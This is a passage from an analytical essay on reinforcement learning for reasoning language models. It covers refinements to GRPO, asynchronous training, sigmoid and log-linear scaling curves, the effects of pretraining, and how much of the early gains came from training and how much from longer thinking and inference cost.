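If the probability of "Wait" in a successful rollout rises from 1% to 3%, its ratio is 3. PPO would ignore the token until the next batch, whereas CISPO keeps raising its probability, but with a capped weight. The cap makes the gradient slightly inaccurate on average but much less noisy, a trade-off that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes. CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many steps, starting from the same pretrained model and using the same data. Khatri and colleagues, who had developed none of these methods, later found that both CISPO and GSPO clearly outperformed DAPO's formula.

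The same report describes a more mundane fix that may have been just as important. Developers generate rollouts with one piece of software and train with another, and MiniMax found that the two gave noticeably different probabilities for the same tokens from the same model. With this mismatch, rewards did not rise. The company traced most of the error to the network's last layer and raised the numerical precision there to 32 bits. This increased the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99, and training then worked. When Khatri and colleagues applied the fix to another model, the estimated ceiling (the pass rate a run would approach with unlimited RL compute) rose from 52% to 61%.

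### Generating and training at the same time

In a simple system, all the chips generate rollouts and then all of them train. Generation can take up to 83% of the total time, according to *Laminar* (2025). Rollouts vary greatly in length, and training cannot begin until the longest one in the batch has finished, as Fu and colleagues (2025) explain in *AReaL*. Many chips are underused during the wait.

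Asynchronous systems use some chips for generation and others for training, and run both continuously. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) sends new weights to the generating chips after every update, even in the middle of a rollout, so the model can begin a solution with one set of weights and finish it with another. On 128 chips, this system reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional one, although the researchers partly estimated the conventional system's speed. Fu and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 2.77 times, with equal or better final performance.

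The drawback is that some training data comes from an older model. In Piché and colleagues' conventional system, training worked with 32 updates per round of generation but failed with 64. *DORA* (2026) examined 365,120 responses from training runs and found no accuracy gap between stale and fresh rollouts after accounting for problem difficulty. Stale rollouts had a lower overall pass rate (55.6% against 58.9%) because hard problems need longer rollouts, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives.

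That finding shows that stale rollouts are as likely to be correct as fresh ones, but a model might still learn less from them. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested this by loosening the clipping so that training could reuse old rollouts heavily. This matched or improved on standard GRPO's average accuracy for four of five models. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that few researchers have analysed these algorithms mathematically, especially with delayed rollouts.

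### What open-weight developers use now

GRPO is still the usual starting point. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), published in May, describes a version with changes that it calls standard across recent open systems. This version uses asymmetric clipping, counts all tokens equally, generates asynchronously, and corrects for differences between the training and generation software. It also drops the KL penalty, which made sense when the reward came from a learned scorer, since such a scorer is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A program that checks answers does not have this limitation, and dropping the penalty removes the need to run a second copy of the model.

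Other projects choose differently among the same techniques. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), published in December, updates weights during generation and discards rollouts that span too many versions of the model. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trained models to review scientific papers, uses GSPO because GRPO is often unstable on large mixture-of-experts models. All the main techniques in these recipes were available by the end of 2025.

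### Were the gains easy, and were they real?

| Refinement | Fault | Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Value model is costly and hard to train | Deletes the value model | Lower memory and compute |
| DAPO | Rollouts too similar; many problems give no signal | Raises a limit and filters groups | AIME score from 30% to 50% (DeepSeek had 47%) |
| Dr. GRPO | Wrong answers grow longer | Deletes two divisions | Shorter wrong answers, similar accuracy |
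| GSPO | Token ratios unreliable in mixture-of-experts models | Uses one ratio per rollout | Stable, faster training; no single figure |
| CISPO | Clipping drops rare but useful words | Caps the weight and keeps the token | DAPO's score in half the steps |
| 32-bit output layer | Two programs disagree about probabilities | Raises numerical precision | Rewards begin to rise |
| Asynchronous generation | Chips wait for the longest rollout | Generates and trains at once | About 2 to 2.8 times faster |

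Most of these changes are repairs one would expect in a young field. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and dropping the KL term are largely deletions, and the precision change is a bug fix. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the variants it covers as GRPO with one or two terms changed. Some of the ideas are also older than reasoning models. Piché and colleagues cite work from 2016 and 2018 on capped importance weights, and adapted their asynchronous design from earlier reinforcement learning systems. GSPO is the strongest candidate for a new idea, but the useful part of it may just be a better rule for what to leave out.

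DAPO needed half as many steps as DeepSeek, CISPO needed half as many as DAPO, and asynchronous generation roughly halved the training time. If these gains multiply, developers could match DeepSeek's January 2025 result on Qwen2.5-32B about eight times faster by September. The true speedup is probably smaller, because some steps take more compute than others (dynamic sampling generates rollouts that it then discards) and a system that already has one improvement may gain less from the next. Even a threefold or fourfold speedup in eight months would be fast, and it would support the view that many easy ideas were available when reasoning training began.

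Not all the reported gains are real, however. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models under uniform conditions. The 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds over 3 percentage points. Changing only the random seed produced scores with a standard deviation of between 5 and 15 points, and different hardware could move a score by up to 8 points. For small models that started from a version of Qwen fine-tuned on R1's outputs, the improvements from further reinforcement learning were no larger than this noise. Reinforcement learning improved ordinary pretrained models more, but many of the resulting models scored below versions that had only had conventional fine-tuning.

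These failures do not undermine DAPO's overall result. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested much smaller models, and most of the failures involved models that had already learned from R1, which left less room for improvement. Yu and colleagues averaged each score over 32 attempts. If their model was as noisy as the small ones, each average would be uncertain by 1 to 3 points, far too little to explain a gain of 20. But that uncertainty could explain the gains of 1 or 2 points that DAPO's breakdown credits to asymmetric clipping and to counting tokens equally, so those are much less certain than the total.

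It is harder to tell whether the gains are shrinking. The 2026 papers mostly offer small adjustments. *Learning from Hard Prompts*, for example, adds fewer than 30 lines of code to DAPO, trains on DAPO's set of 17,000 problems, and compares its method with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, all at least a year old. Small adjustments are what one would expect if the large, obvious faults had already been fixed. But academic groups usually work with small models, and the leading companies do not publish their algorithms, so a major improvement could easily have stayed private.

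AI systems can now search for such adjustments too. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), AI agents designed and tested new variants of GRPO. One scored 34 points below the original on a weighted average of mathematics benchmarks, and another scored about 5 points above it. If this kind of search is cheap enough to run, small gains could continue for some time after people have found the easy ones. However, some fixes, such as correcting a precision error, can help only once, and asynchronous generation can add little more once every chip is busy.

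## How does performance rise as a training run gets longer?

The small-base explanation for high early returns assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about the same amount to a score. Within a single training run, this seems to hold only for the middle part. The main evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) comparing training runs. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set repeatedly. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 similar problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

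### The S-shaped curve

The pass rate rose quickly for the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, and then followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, so a lower value means faster progress. A larger B makes the curve steeper, so most of the gain happens within a narrower range of compute.

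Suppose R₀ is 0.20, A is 0.61, B is 1 and Cmid is 2,000 GPU-hours.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.237 | |
| 2,000 | 0.405 | 0.17 |
| 20,000 | 0.573 | 0.17 |
| 200,000 | 0.606 | 0.03 |

Someone who stopped at 20,000 hours would have seen two equal gains in a row and might well have expected a third.

The real curves were steeper than this, with B at 1.92 for the study's main recipe. At that value, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about 10 times as much compute, compared with 81 times when B is 1. A fixed model trained on a fixed set of problems therefore gets most of its gain from roughly one tenfold increase in compute. To keep gaining from much larger increases, a developer has to change something else too, such as the model, the problems or the length of the rollouts.

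### Forecasting the second half of a run

Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing techniques they could find into a recipe called ScaleRL, which includes CISPO's capped weights, asynchronous generation and the 32-bit output layer. They used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on faster chips. A sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 hours, with a ceiling of 0.645, closely predicted the rest of the run. They repeated the exercise with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 hours of a 45,000-hour run.

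This test was easier than it sounds because the model had little left to gain. By the fitted curve, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, a rise of at most 0.03 in the pass rate. Based on separate runs of the same recipe, the ceiling was uncertain by about 0.02, so the predicted rise was not much larger than the noise. The fits for Scout and for the study's main 16,000-hour runs also used data only up to the point where the model had made about 90% of its gain. These results show that developers can forecast the end of a run once it has begun to level off, but they don't show that developers can predict the ceiling from the first few per cent of the gain.

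The long run is better evidence about the shape of the curve. Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law, in which the distance to some final value shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of the run. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, when they left out the first 1,500 hours, and 0.74 when they left out the first 5,000. The sigmoid predicted 0.645 in both cases, and the run leveled off near that score.

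### Speed and ceiling

In this curve, Cmid and B describe how quickly a recipe improves, and A describes the score it approaches with enough training. A recipe with a low Cmid or a high B can therefore lead in a short comparison but lose to one with a higher A in a longer run.

Khatri and colleagues began with a basic version of GRPO and changed one thing at a time to see how each choice affected the ceiling and the speed of training. Replacing DAPO's loss formula with GSPO or CISPO raised the ceiling, as did using a 32-bit output layer (from 0.52 to 0.61). Asynchronous generation with PipelineRL mainly made training faster, and how the advantages were normalised made little difference. They also tried a simple curriculum that permanently dropped any problem the model had solved at least 90% of the time. They count this among the changes that mainly affect speed, although it also seemed to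 raise the ceiling in this first set of experiments.

They then started from the full ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time. This time the ceiling barely changed, and all the variants ended within about 0.02 of each other, including the one without the 32-bit layer and the one with DAPO's loss. The choices still affected speed. With a common ceiling for all the variants, B was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO.

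The two sets of results disagree about the ceiling, probably because the basic recipe was unstable. It broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts ran into the length limit. The first experiments ran for 3,500 to 4,000 hours, and Khatri and colleagues extended only the variants that proved stable, to about 6,000 hours with the 32-bit layer and 7,000 with CISPO. The fits normally left out the first 1,500 hours, so the least stable recipes had the narrowest range of compute for estimating a ceiling. A low ceiling for such a recipe may partly reflect training that was about to fail. Several fixes can remove the same instability, and once one has done so, the others add less. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore measures what higher precision did for a weak recipe, and adding it to the gains from other fixes would overstate their combined effect. Higher precision is still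 worth using, since it improved training on Scout even within the full recipe.

Making things bigger raised the ceiling more reliably than changing the algorithm.

| Run | Ceiling | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer rollouts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
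| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches both slowed training at first. After 2,542 hours, the basic run had made half of its total gain, while the run with longer rollouts had made only about 6% of its own. Short rollouts would therefore have been the better choice only for a developer with a small budget. The larger model did not have this slow start here, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

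### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

Companies that train large models tend to publish straight lines instead. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the April announcement of a new reasoning model, plots the pass rate on the training problems against the number of RL steps and reports log-linear growth, meaning that each tenfold increase in steps adds the same amount to the pass rate. Accuracy also rose smoothly on problems outside the training set. Meta did not say how much compute it used, and the number of steps is an imperfect substitute because each step takes more compute as rollouts get longer.

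A straight line and a sigmoid can both fit the same results, because a sigmoid is nearly straight around its midpoint. Its slope on a logarithmic compute axis depends on the share of the gain already made multiplied by the share still to come, so it stays within about a sixth of its maximum between 30% and 70% of the gain. This stretch covers a 5.4-fold increase in compute if B is 1, but only a 2.4-fold increase if B is 1.92, so a much longer straight line would then need some other explanation.

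In one case the explanation is that the setup changed during training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes log-linear improvement over thousands of steps in a trillion-parameter model. During the science and mathematics part of this training, Microsoft raised the output limit in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. It also replaced the pretrained model with newer versions, each time fine-tuning the new version on about a million rollouts from the training so far before resuming reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues found that longer rollouts and a stronger starting model both raise the performance ceiling, so Microsoft's line probably joins the rising parts of several sigmoids. If so, it is better evidence of how a company improves its models over a year than of what one long run can do.

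Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, proposed a law that sounds similar but has a different shape. They applied GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained 63 models in all. Their law concerns the error rate L, the share of problems that the model gets wrong:

log L = −k log C + E

Both axes are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by the same factor. If k were 0.1, for example, three tenfold increases would reduce the error rate from 60% to 48%, then 38%, then 30%. The pass rate would rise by 12 points, then 10, then 8. The gains keep shrinking, but the pass rate can continue to rise toward 100%.

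Larger models learned more from the same compute, but the benefit of extra size shrank as models grew. Beyond 32 billion parameters, it was so small that the 32-billion model beat the 72-billion one early in training at equal compute. Tan and colleagues could predict the 72-billion model's progress from that of the smaller models. They also found that training repeatedly on a small set of problems worked nearly as well as using new ones.

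Under Tan and colleagues' law, errors would keep falling towards zero, which contradicts Khatri and colleagues' ceiling of 0.645. The most likely reason is that Tan and colleagues' runs were too short to level off. They trained on about 50,000 problems, and their instruction-tuned models wrote answers of only about 700 to 1,400 tokens, far shorter than those of current reasoning models. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to half of a much longer run, it wrongly predicted a perfect score.

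### Which curve predicts better?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid and log-linear laws. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued each run to step 350, nearly doubling the compute used.

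Over the first 200 steps, the log-linear and sigmoid curves were often almost indistinguishable. They diverged only in the extra training, where neither was always the better predictor. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The mixed run levelled off, so the log-linear curve overshot its later scores by more and more, and the sigmoid predicted them better on average. On the 2024 AIME, for example, the log-linear curve implied that the mixed run would gain about 6.6 percentage points with each doubling of compute, while the sigmoid put the ceiling at 46.6%, barely above the 46.2% that the model had scored at step 200.

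Cheng and colleagues do not establish why the two runs differed. The mixed run may have been further along its curve, since the model trained on mathematics alone had reached only 33.1% on the same test. If so, the mathematics run's curve would also have bent with more compute.

Fitted ceilings are much less reliable than short-range predictions. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, sigmoids fitted to the same scores from the mixed run gave a ceiling of 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in steps. The model had reached 36.7% by step 200, so the estimated room for improvement was either 11.8 or 1.3 percentage points, depending on the unit. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating such values as long-run limits. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics, the main subject of training.

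Cheng and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which training shifts probability towards reasoning strategies that work, and showed that each curve approximates the model's progress over a limited range. This explains why both curves fit so well, but it gives no reason to trust either one far outside the data. Forecasting is difficult in practice because a published curve that is still straight contains very little information about where it will bend.

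### Why one run's ceiling is not the method's ceiling

The ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' formula applies to one model and one set of training data. A model learns nothing from problems that it always or never solves, so as it improves, a fixed set can run short of useful problems well before the model reaches a perfect score. This is probably partly why the curves flatten, although the study did not test it. Adding new problems of the right difficulty could make performance rise again.

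The choice of test also affects the shape of the curve. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten as it nears that limit, even if the model's ability keeps rising. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, so further training could add at most three points. Those last points can still matter a good deal on tasks with many steps, because going from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the errors.

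Whether performance rises predictably with training can depend on how it is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games and found that the average game score did not follow a predictable curve as compute grew. They also gave the agents Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, by checking which of two agents did better on each of many game levels. Elo has no upper limit, and it rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, closely enough to predict results at up to 100 times the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 220 to 240 points, which on the usual Elo scale means that the agent with more training would win about four comparisons in five. These were small networks that learned from scratch, so the result may not carry over to language models, but it suggests that some plateaus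 in pass rates may come from the measure rather than the training method.

A pass rate can also overstate progress. Khatri and colleagues tested mainly on problems from the same source as the training set. In their runs with small batches, the pass rate on these problems kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early.

### How pretraining changes the curve

The most direct evidence that the ceiling depends on the starting model comes from chess. For *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on records of human games. They then fine-tuned each model to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied GRPO on chess puzzles. Using chess made it practical to run 36 combinations of model size, pretraining and reinforcement learning.

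Ten of the runs used 20-million-parameter models with the same architecture, puzzles and algorithm, differing only in how much pretraining they had received. Their fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, a nearly fourfold difference that came from pretraining. A model's error in predicting the next move after pretraining was a good guide to its ceiling. For larger models, the runs were too short to estimate a ceiling, so Shen and colleagues used a log-linear fit instead.

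Better pretraining gave those models higher scores at any given amount of RL compute, and it made each tenfold increase in RL compute raise scores by more. The second effect depended mostly on the amount of pretraining data and only weakly on model size. A company that improves its pretraining can therefore expect more from the same reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to divide a reasoning model's gains between the two stages. If developers improved both after 2024, part of the faster progress came from the combination.

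The results also help in judging how long catch-up scaling could last, because they give an estimate of the best share of compute for reinforcement learning. In the fitted law, that share rose with the total budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. At small budgets, reinforcement learning on a barely pretrained model mostly wasted compute. If a similar pattern holds for large language models, the best share will keep rising as budgets grow, and compute for reinforcement learning could grow faster than compute for pretraining for some time even after developers have corrected the initial neglect.

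The percentages themselves should not be applied to frontier models, which are thousands of times larger. When Shen and colleagues left out the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from the smaller models, the error was about three times as large as when they left out any other size. Chess puzzles are also unusually similar to the games in the pretraining data. However, Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a billion-parameter language model, applying reinforcement learning to 14 versions pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The versions with more pretraining again reached higher scores and improved faster.

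## Did the first gains come from training or from longer thinking?

Unlike their predecessors, the early reasoning models had weights changed by reinforcement learning and wrote far more before answering. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, larger inference budgets and long chains of thought all arrived within a few months, so timing alone cannot show which raised the scores. The answer affects how long the gains can last, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every user, while a longer chain of thought costs money with every question.

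Two analyses of much the same data disagree. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI attributed the gains about equally to training and longer thinking. Two months later, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), attributed most of them to longer thinking.

### Converting a score into compute

Ho and Berg expressed the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. They fitted an S-shaped curve from pretraining compute to benchmark score, using a family of models whose compute was known or estimated, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute of the model's non-reasoning counterpart.

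Suppose the counterpart scores 50%, and the curve implies that ten times its compute would raise this to 75%. A reasoning model that scores 75% then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. The gain of o1 over GPT-4o was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Ho and Berg think that training o1 took less than 20% more compute than training GPT-4o, so this small addition improved the score on this benchmark about as much as a ninefold increase in compute would have.

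They repeated the calculation with other OpenAI models, two Claude models and two mathematics benchmarks. The tenfold central estimate and its range from 1 to 100 come from these calculations. At least on these benchmarks, a tenfold gain is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models.

The range is so wide partly because an S-shaped curve flattens near the top. On the imaginary curve above, raising the score from 60% to 63% increases the estimated gain by about a third, from 2.3 to 3.1. Raising it from 90% to 93% more than doubles the estimate, from 100 to about 230. Very large values are also hypothetical, because there isn't enough text to pretrain a model on that scale.

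Ho and Berg also point to a bias that could make their estimates too low. Their curve attributes all the progress within a model family to compute, although developers were improving their pretraining methods at the same time. This overstates the effect of compute, so the curve reaches o1's score with too little compute.

The choice of model pairs could bias the estimates in either direction. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, in which case some of o3's apparent gain came from a better starting model. A much better undisclosed base model is unlikely to explain the earlier jump to o1, because *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models fell only slowly from 2022 to early 2026. The gap between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 probably understates what reasoning training added, because V3 had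 learned partly from the outputs of an early version of R1.

About a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had scores for matched pairs showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models did little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. One explanation is that developers can train more easily on tasks with checkable answers, though o1 also beat the larger GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended, creative answers. But most benchmarks have checkable answers, so the share of real work that gained nothing is probably higher than a tenth.

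### Comparing answers of equal length

Ho and Berg split the gain between training and longer thinking using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed that Anthropic made it by applying reasoning training to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off to training, and the further improvement from turning thinking on to longer thinking. Each contributed about half the gain on a logarithmic scale, so if the total was tenfold, each accounted for a factor of about 3.2.

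But even with thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Some of the gain that Ho and Berg attributed to training therefore came from longer thinking, as they acknowledged.

Ord used the same data and the same assumption about the two models, but compared them at equal length. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at several thinking budgets against the logarithm of the token count, and the points fell close to a straight line. He then extended the line back to the older model's token count. The line's height above the older model's score at that point is the gain from training, and the rise along the line from there is the gain from longer thinking.

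| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest chains had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. That increase in length added 28 points, or 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the length of the answer would add about as much as the 6 points gained from training at equal length.

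The two analyses are closer than they appear from their headlines. On Ord's line for MATH, writing two to three times as many tokens adds 6 to 9 points. Adding the 6-point gain at equal length would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking 12 to 15 points above its predecessor, or 35% to 44% of the full gain. Ho and Berg's method attributes all 12 to 15 points to training. Most of the remaining difference comes from measuring in compute multiples rather than percentage points.

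Ord's result depends on a few data points from one company's model and on a straight-line fit that cannot continue to 100%. He tried S-shaped curves on the Mock AIME data, where the problem is worst, and the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the gain from longer thinking. If Anthropic also improved the base model between the two versions, reasoning training accounts for even less of the gain than the table shows. His measurement seems sound for this pair of models, but it is weak evidence about later generations, which developers trained with far more RL compute.

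### Sharing the credit

The effects of training and longer thinking are hard to separate, because models gain little from long chains of thought without reasoning training. Ord accepts this and describes the training as unlocking the longer chains. But his method adds training first and length second, and the order affects how much of the gain it credits to each.

Suppose the older model would gain nothing on MATH from 30 times as many tokens. If length is added first, it contributes 0 points and training contributes all 34. If training is added first, it contributes 6 points and length contributes 28. Neither order is more correct. Averaging them gives 20 points to training and 14 to length, which reverses Ord's conclusion. If the older model would instead gain 10 points from the extra tokens, the averages would be 15 for training and 19 for length.

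Neither analysis measures how well the older model would do with the larger budget. One could estimate this, for example, by having the older model make many attempts and taking its most common answer.

Other experiments make it hard to credit length alone for the gains. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested reasoning models by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop, which made them continue. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the extra tokens and sometimes fell. Ord's straight line therefore describes a model using the kind of reasoning chains its training prepared it to use, rather than a general law about length.

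Training can also help when the model skips its long chain of thought. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. They inserted a short statement that thinking was already finished, so the model went straight to its solution. On two theorem-proving benchmarks, it did about as well as with full thinking while using less than a third of the tokens, and it did far better than an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. On most of the other benchmarks, a single attempt without thinking was less accurate than one with it.

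They then gave both modes the same number of tokens. With 700 tokens on a set of contest problems, the model scored 51.3% without the thinking stage and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, single attempts were more accurate with thinking. Part of the difference at small budgets is an artefact, since a model that runs out of tokens partway through its thinking has to guess. The comparison with the ordinary Qwen model is more informative and suggests that learning from reasoning chains improved the solutions themselves on some tasks. However, the reasoning model learned by imitating R1 rather than through its own reinforcement learning, and the comparison did not control for answer length.

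How much recent models gain from further thinking also depends on the task and on how much thinking they already do. *ReasonLab* (2026), which tested models on multiple-choice questions, reports a large improvement when reasoning is switched on, then little further gain as the token budget grows. At the medium setting, models used only 7% to 20% of the tokens they were allowed, so raising the limit could hardly have changed their answers. *GIM* (2026) compared thinking levels on more varied tasks. Going from low to medium helped most on spatial problems, where going from medium to high helped only about 30% as much. On logical reasoning, the second step helped 84% as much as the first.

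### Paying for every answer

How much of the first gains to credit to training and how much to longer thinking depends partly on definitions, but the cost of longer answers is easy to calculate. At $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, and one 30 times as long costs 15 cents, which is still trivial compared with the wage of someone who can solve competition problems. Another 30-fold increase would bring the cost to $4.50, and a third to $135. The first increase was easy to afford because answers had been so cheap, much as the first tenfold increases in RL compute were affordable because RL had started from a low base.

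Some buyers have already reached the limit of what they will spend. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks are not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Chip supply is another constraint, though it is easing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, capacity would take a little over two years to grow 30-fold, and new users will want some of it.

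Higher spending per task, however, does not always mean that progress is using up a limited resource. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates thinking longer about the same task from taking on a bigger one. If a model moves from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks and uses eight times as many tokens, its cost relative to a person's stays the same. Developers can repeat that kind of gain without making the model more expensive than a human worker, which they cannot do indefinitely if each gain comes from spending a larger share of the human cost on the same task.

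Ord's comparison holds the tasks fixed, so the 30-fold increase is the kind that cannot continue indefinitely. Greenblatt suspects that most progress during 2025 was of the other kind, with some exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His graphs use invented data, so this is a conjecture. One test would be whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks has been doubling faster than the time horizon. If the two have grown at the same rate, longer horizons have not made AI work less competitive with human work.

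### Fewer tokens for the same score

The cost of a given level of ability also falls after a model first reaches it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at its high setting needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low setting needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to fivefold a year.

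Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of benchmark prices, finds the same range. At that pace, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in one and a half to two years. The fall may be slower in ordinary use, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice. Epoch AI also agrees with Ord that new, harder tasks often need long outputs, so the first people to use models for them will still pay a lot.

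Part of the saving comes from turning long thinking into training data. Once a model has reached a correct answer through a long chain of thought, developers can train another model on that chain. In 2025 Epoch AI suggested that this was why the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3 did so well on the AIME. Gains that one model gets from inference compute can be trained into the next model's weights, so any measured division of credit between training and longer thinking will change over time.

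Results from autumn 2026 show that efficiency is still improving, though not on every task. Artificial Analysis reports independent tests of OpenAI's models in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). The results are for each model's highest thinking setting, except the token range for GPT-6.1 Sol, which covers all settings.

| Comparison | Score | Output tokens | Cost per task |
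|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol, coding | 2 points higher | About one third | About the same |
| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol, general index | Equal | About 10% fewer | 75% higher |
| GPT-6.1 Sol against GPT-6 Sol, general index | 4 points higher | 10–30% more | 31% lower |

Astra saved many tokens in coding but few elsewhere. GPT-6.1 Sol used more tokens than the model it replaced, but at its low and medium settings, no other model scored higher with as few tokens. Anthropic raised token use further with Claude Fable 5.1, which led the general index in early September.

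Whether two models have "the same score" can depend on which figures are used. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were level on the general index on 3 September, but the company's figures from 29 September imply a six-point lead for Astra, probably because the mix of tests had changed. Astra's efficiency gain would look much larger on the later figures.

Costs can also fall without any saving in tokens. By November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But OpenAI charged a fifth as much for Sol's output tokens as it had for Astra's, and a tenth as much for input stored from earlier steps. Those prices could account for the entire difference. The lower prices may reflect a smaller model, better software or a thinner profit margin, but outsiders cannot tell which.

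If tokens become cheaper, developers can let their best models think for longer at the same cost. A new model that needs fewer tokens to match an old one saves users money on old tasks, but the hardest new tasks may still need reasoning as long as before.

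## How much of the gain was catch-up spending rather than new ideas?

The early gains that didn't come from longer thinking came from reinforcement learning itself, which cost so little at first that developers could multiply their spending on it many times over and barely change their budgets. On the public evidence, growth in RL compute probably explains more than half of what reinforcement learning added to mathematics scores in the first year after o1, and refinements to the method explain much of the rest. This rough estimate takes as given the idea of rewarding only correct answers, without which the extra spending would have improved scores very little.

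### How fast RL compute grew

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much RL compute. The tenfold figure comes from a graph from o3's launch that plots both models' AIME scores against training compute. OpenAI did not specify what kind of compute this was, but Epoch AI has a good argument that it was only RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the graph used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%. A model with so little training in total could hardly do that.

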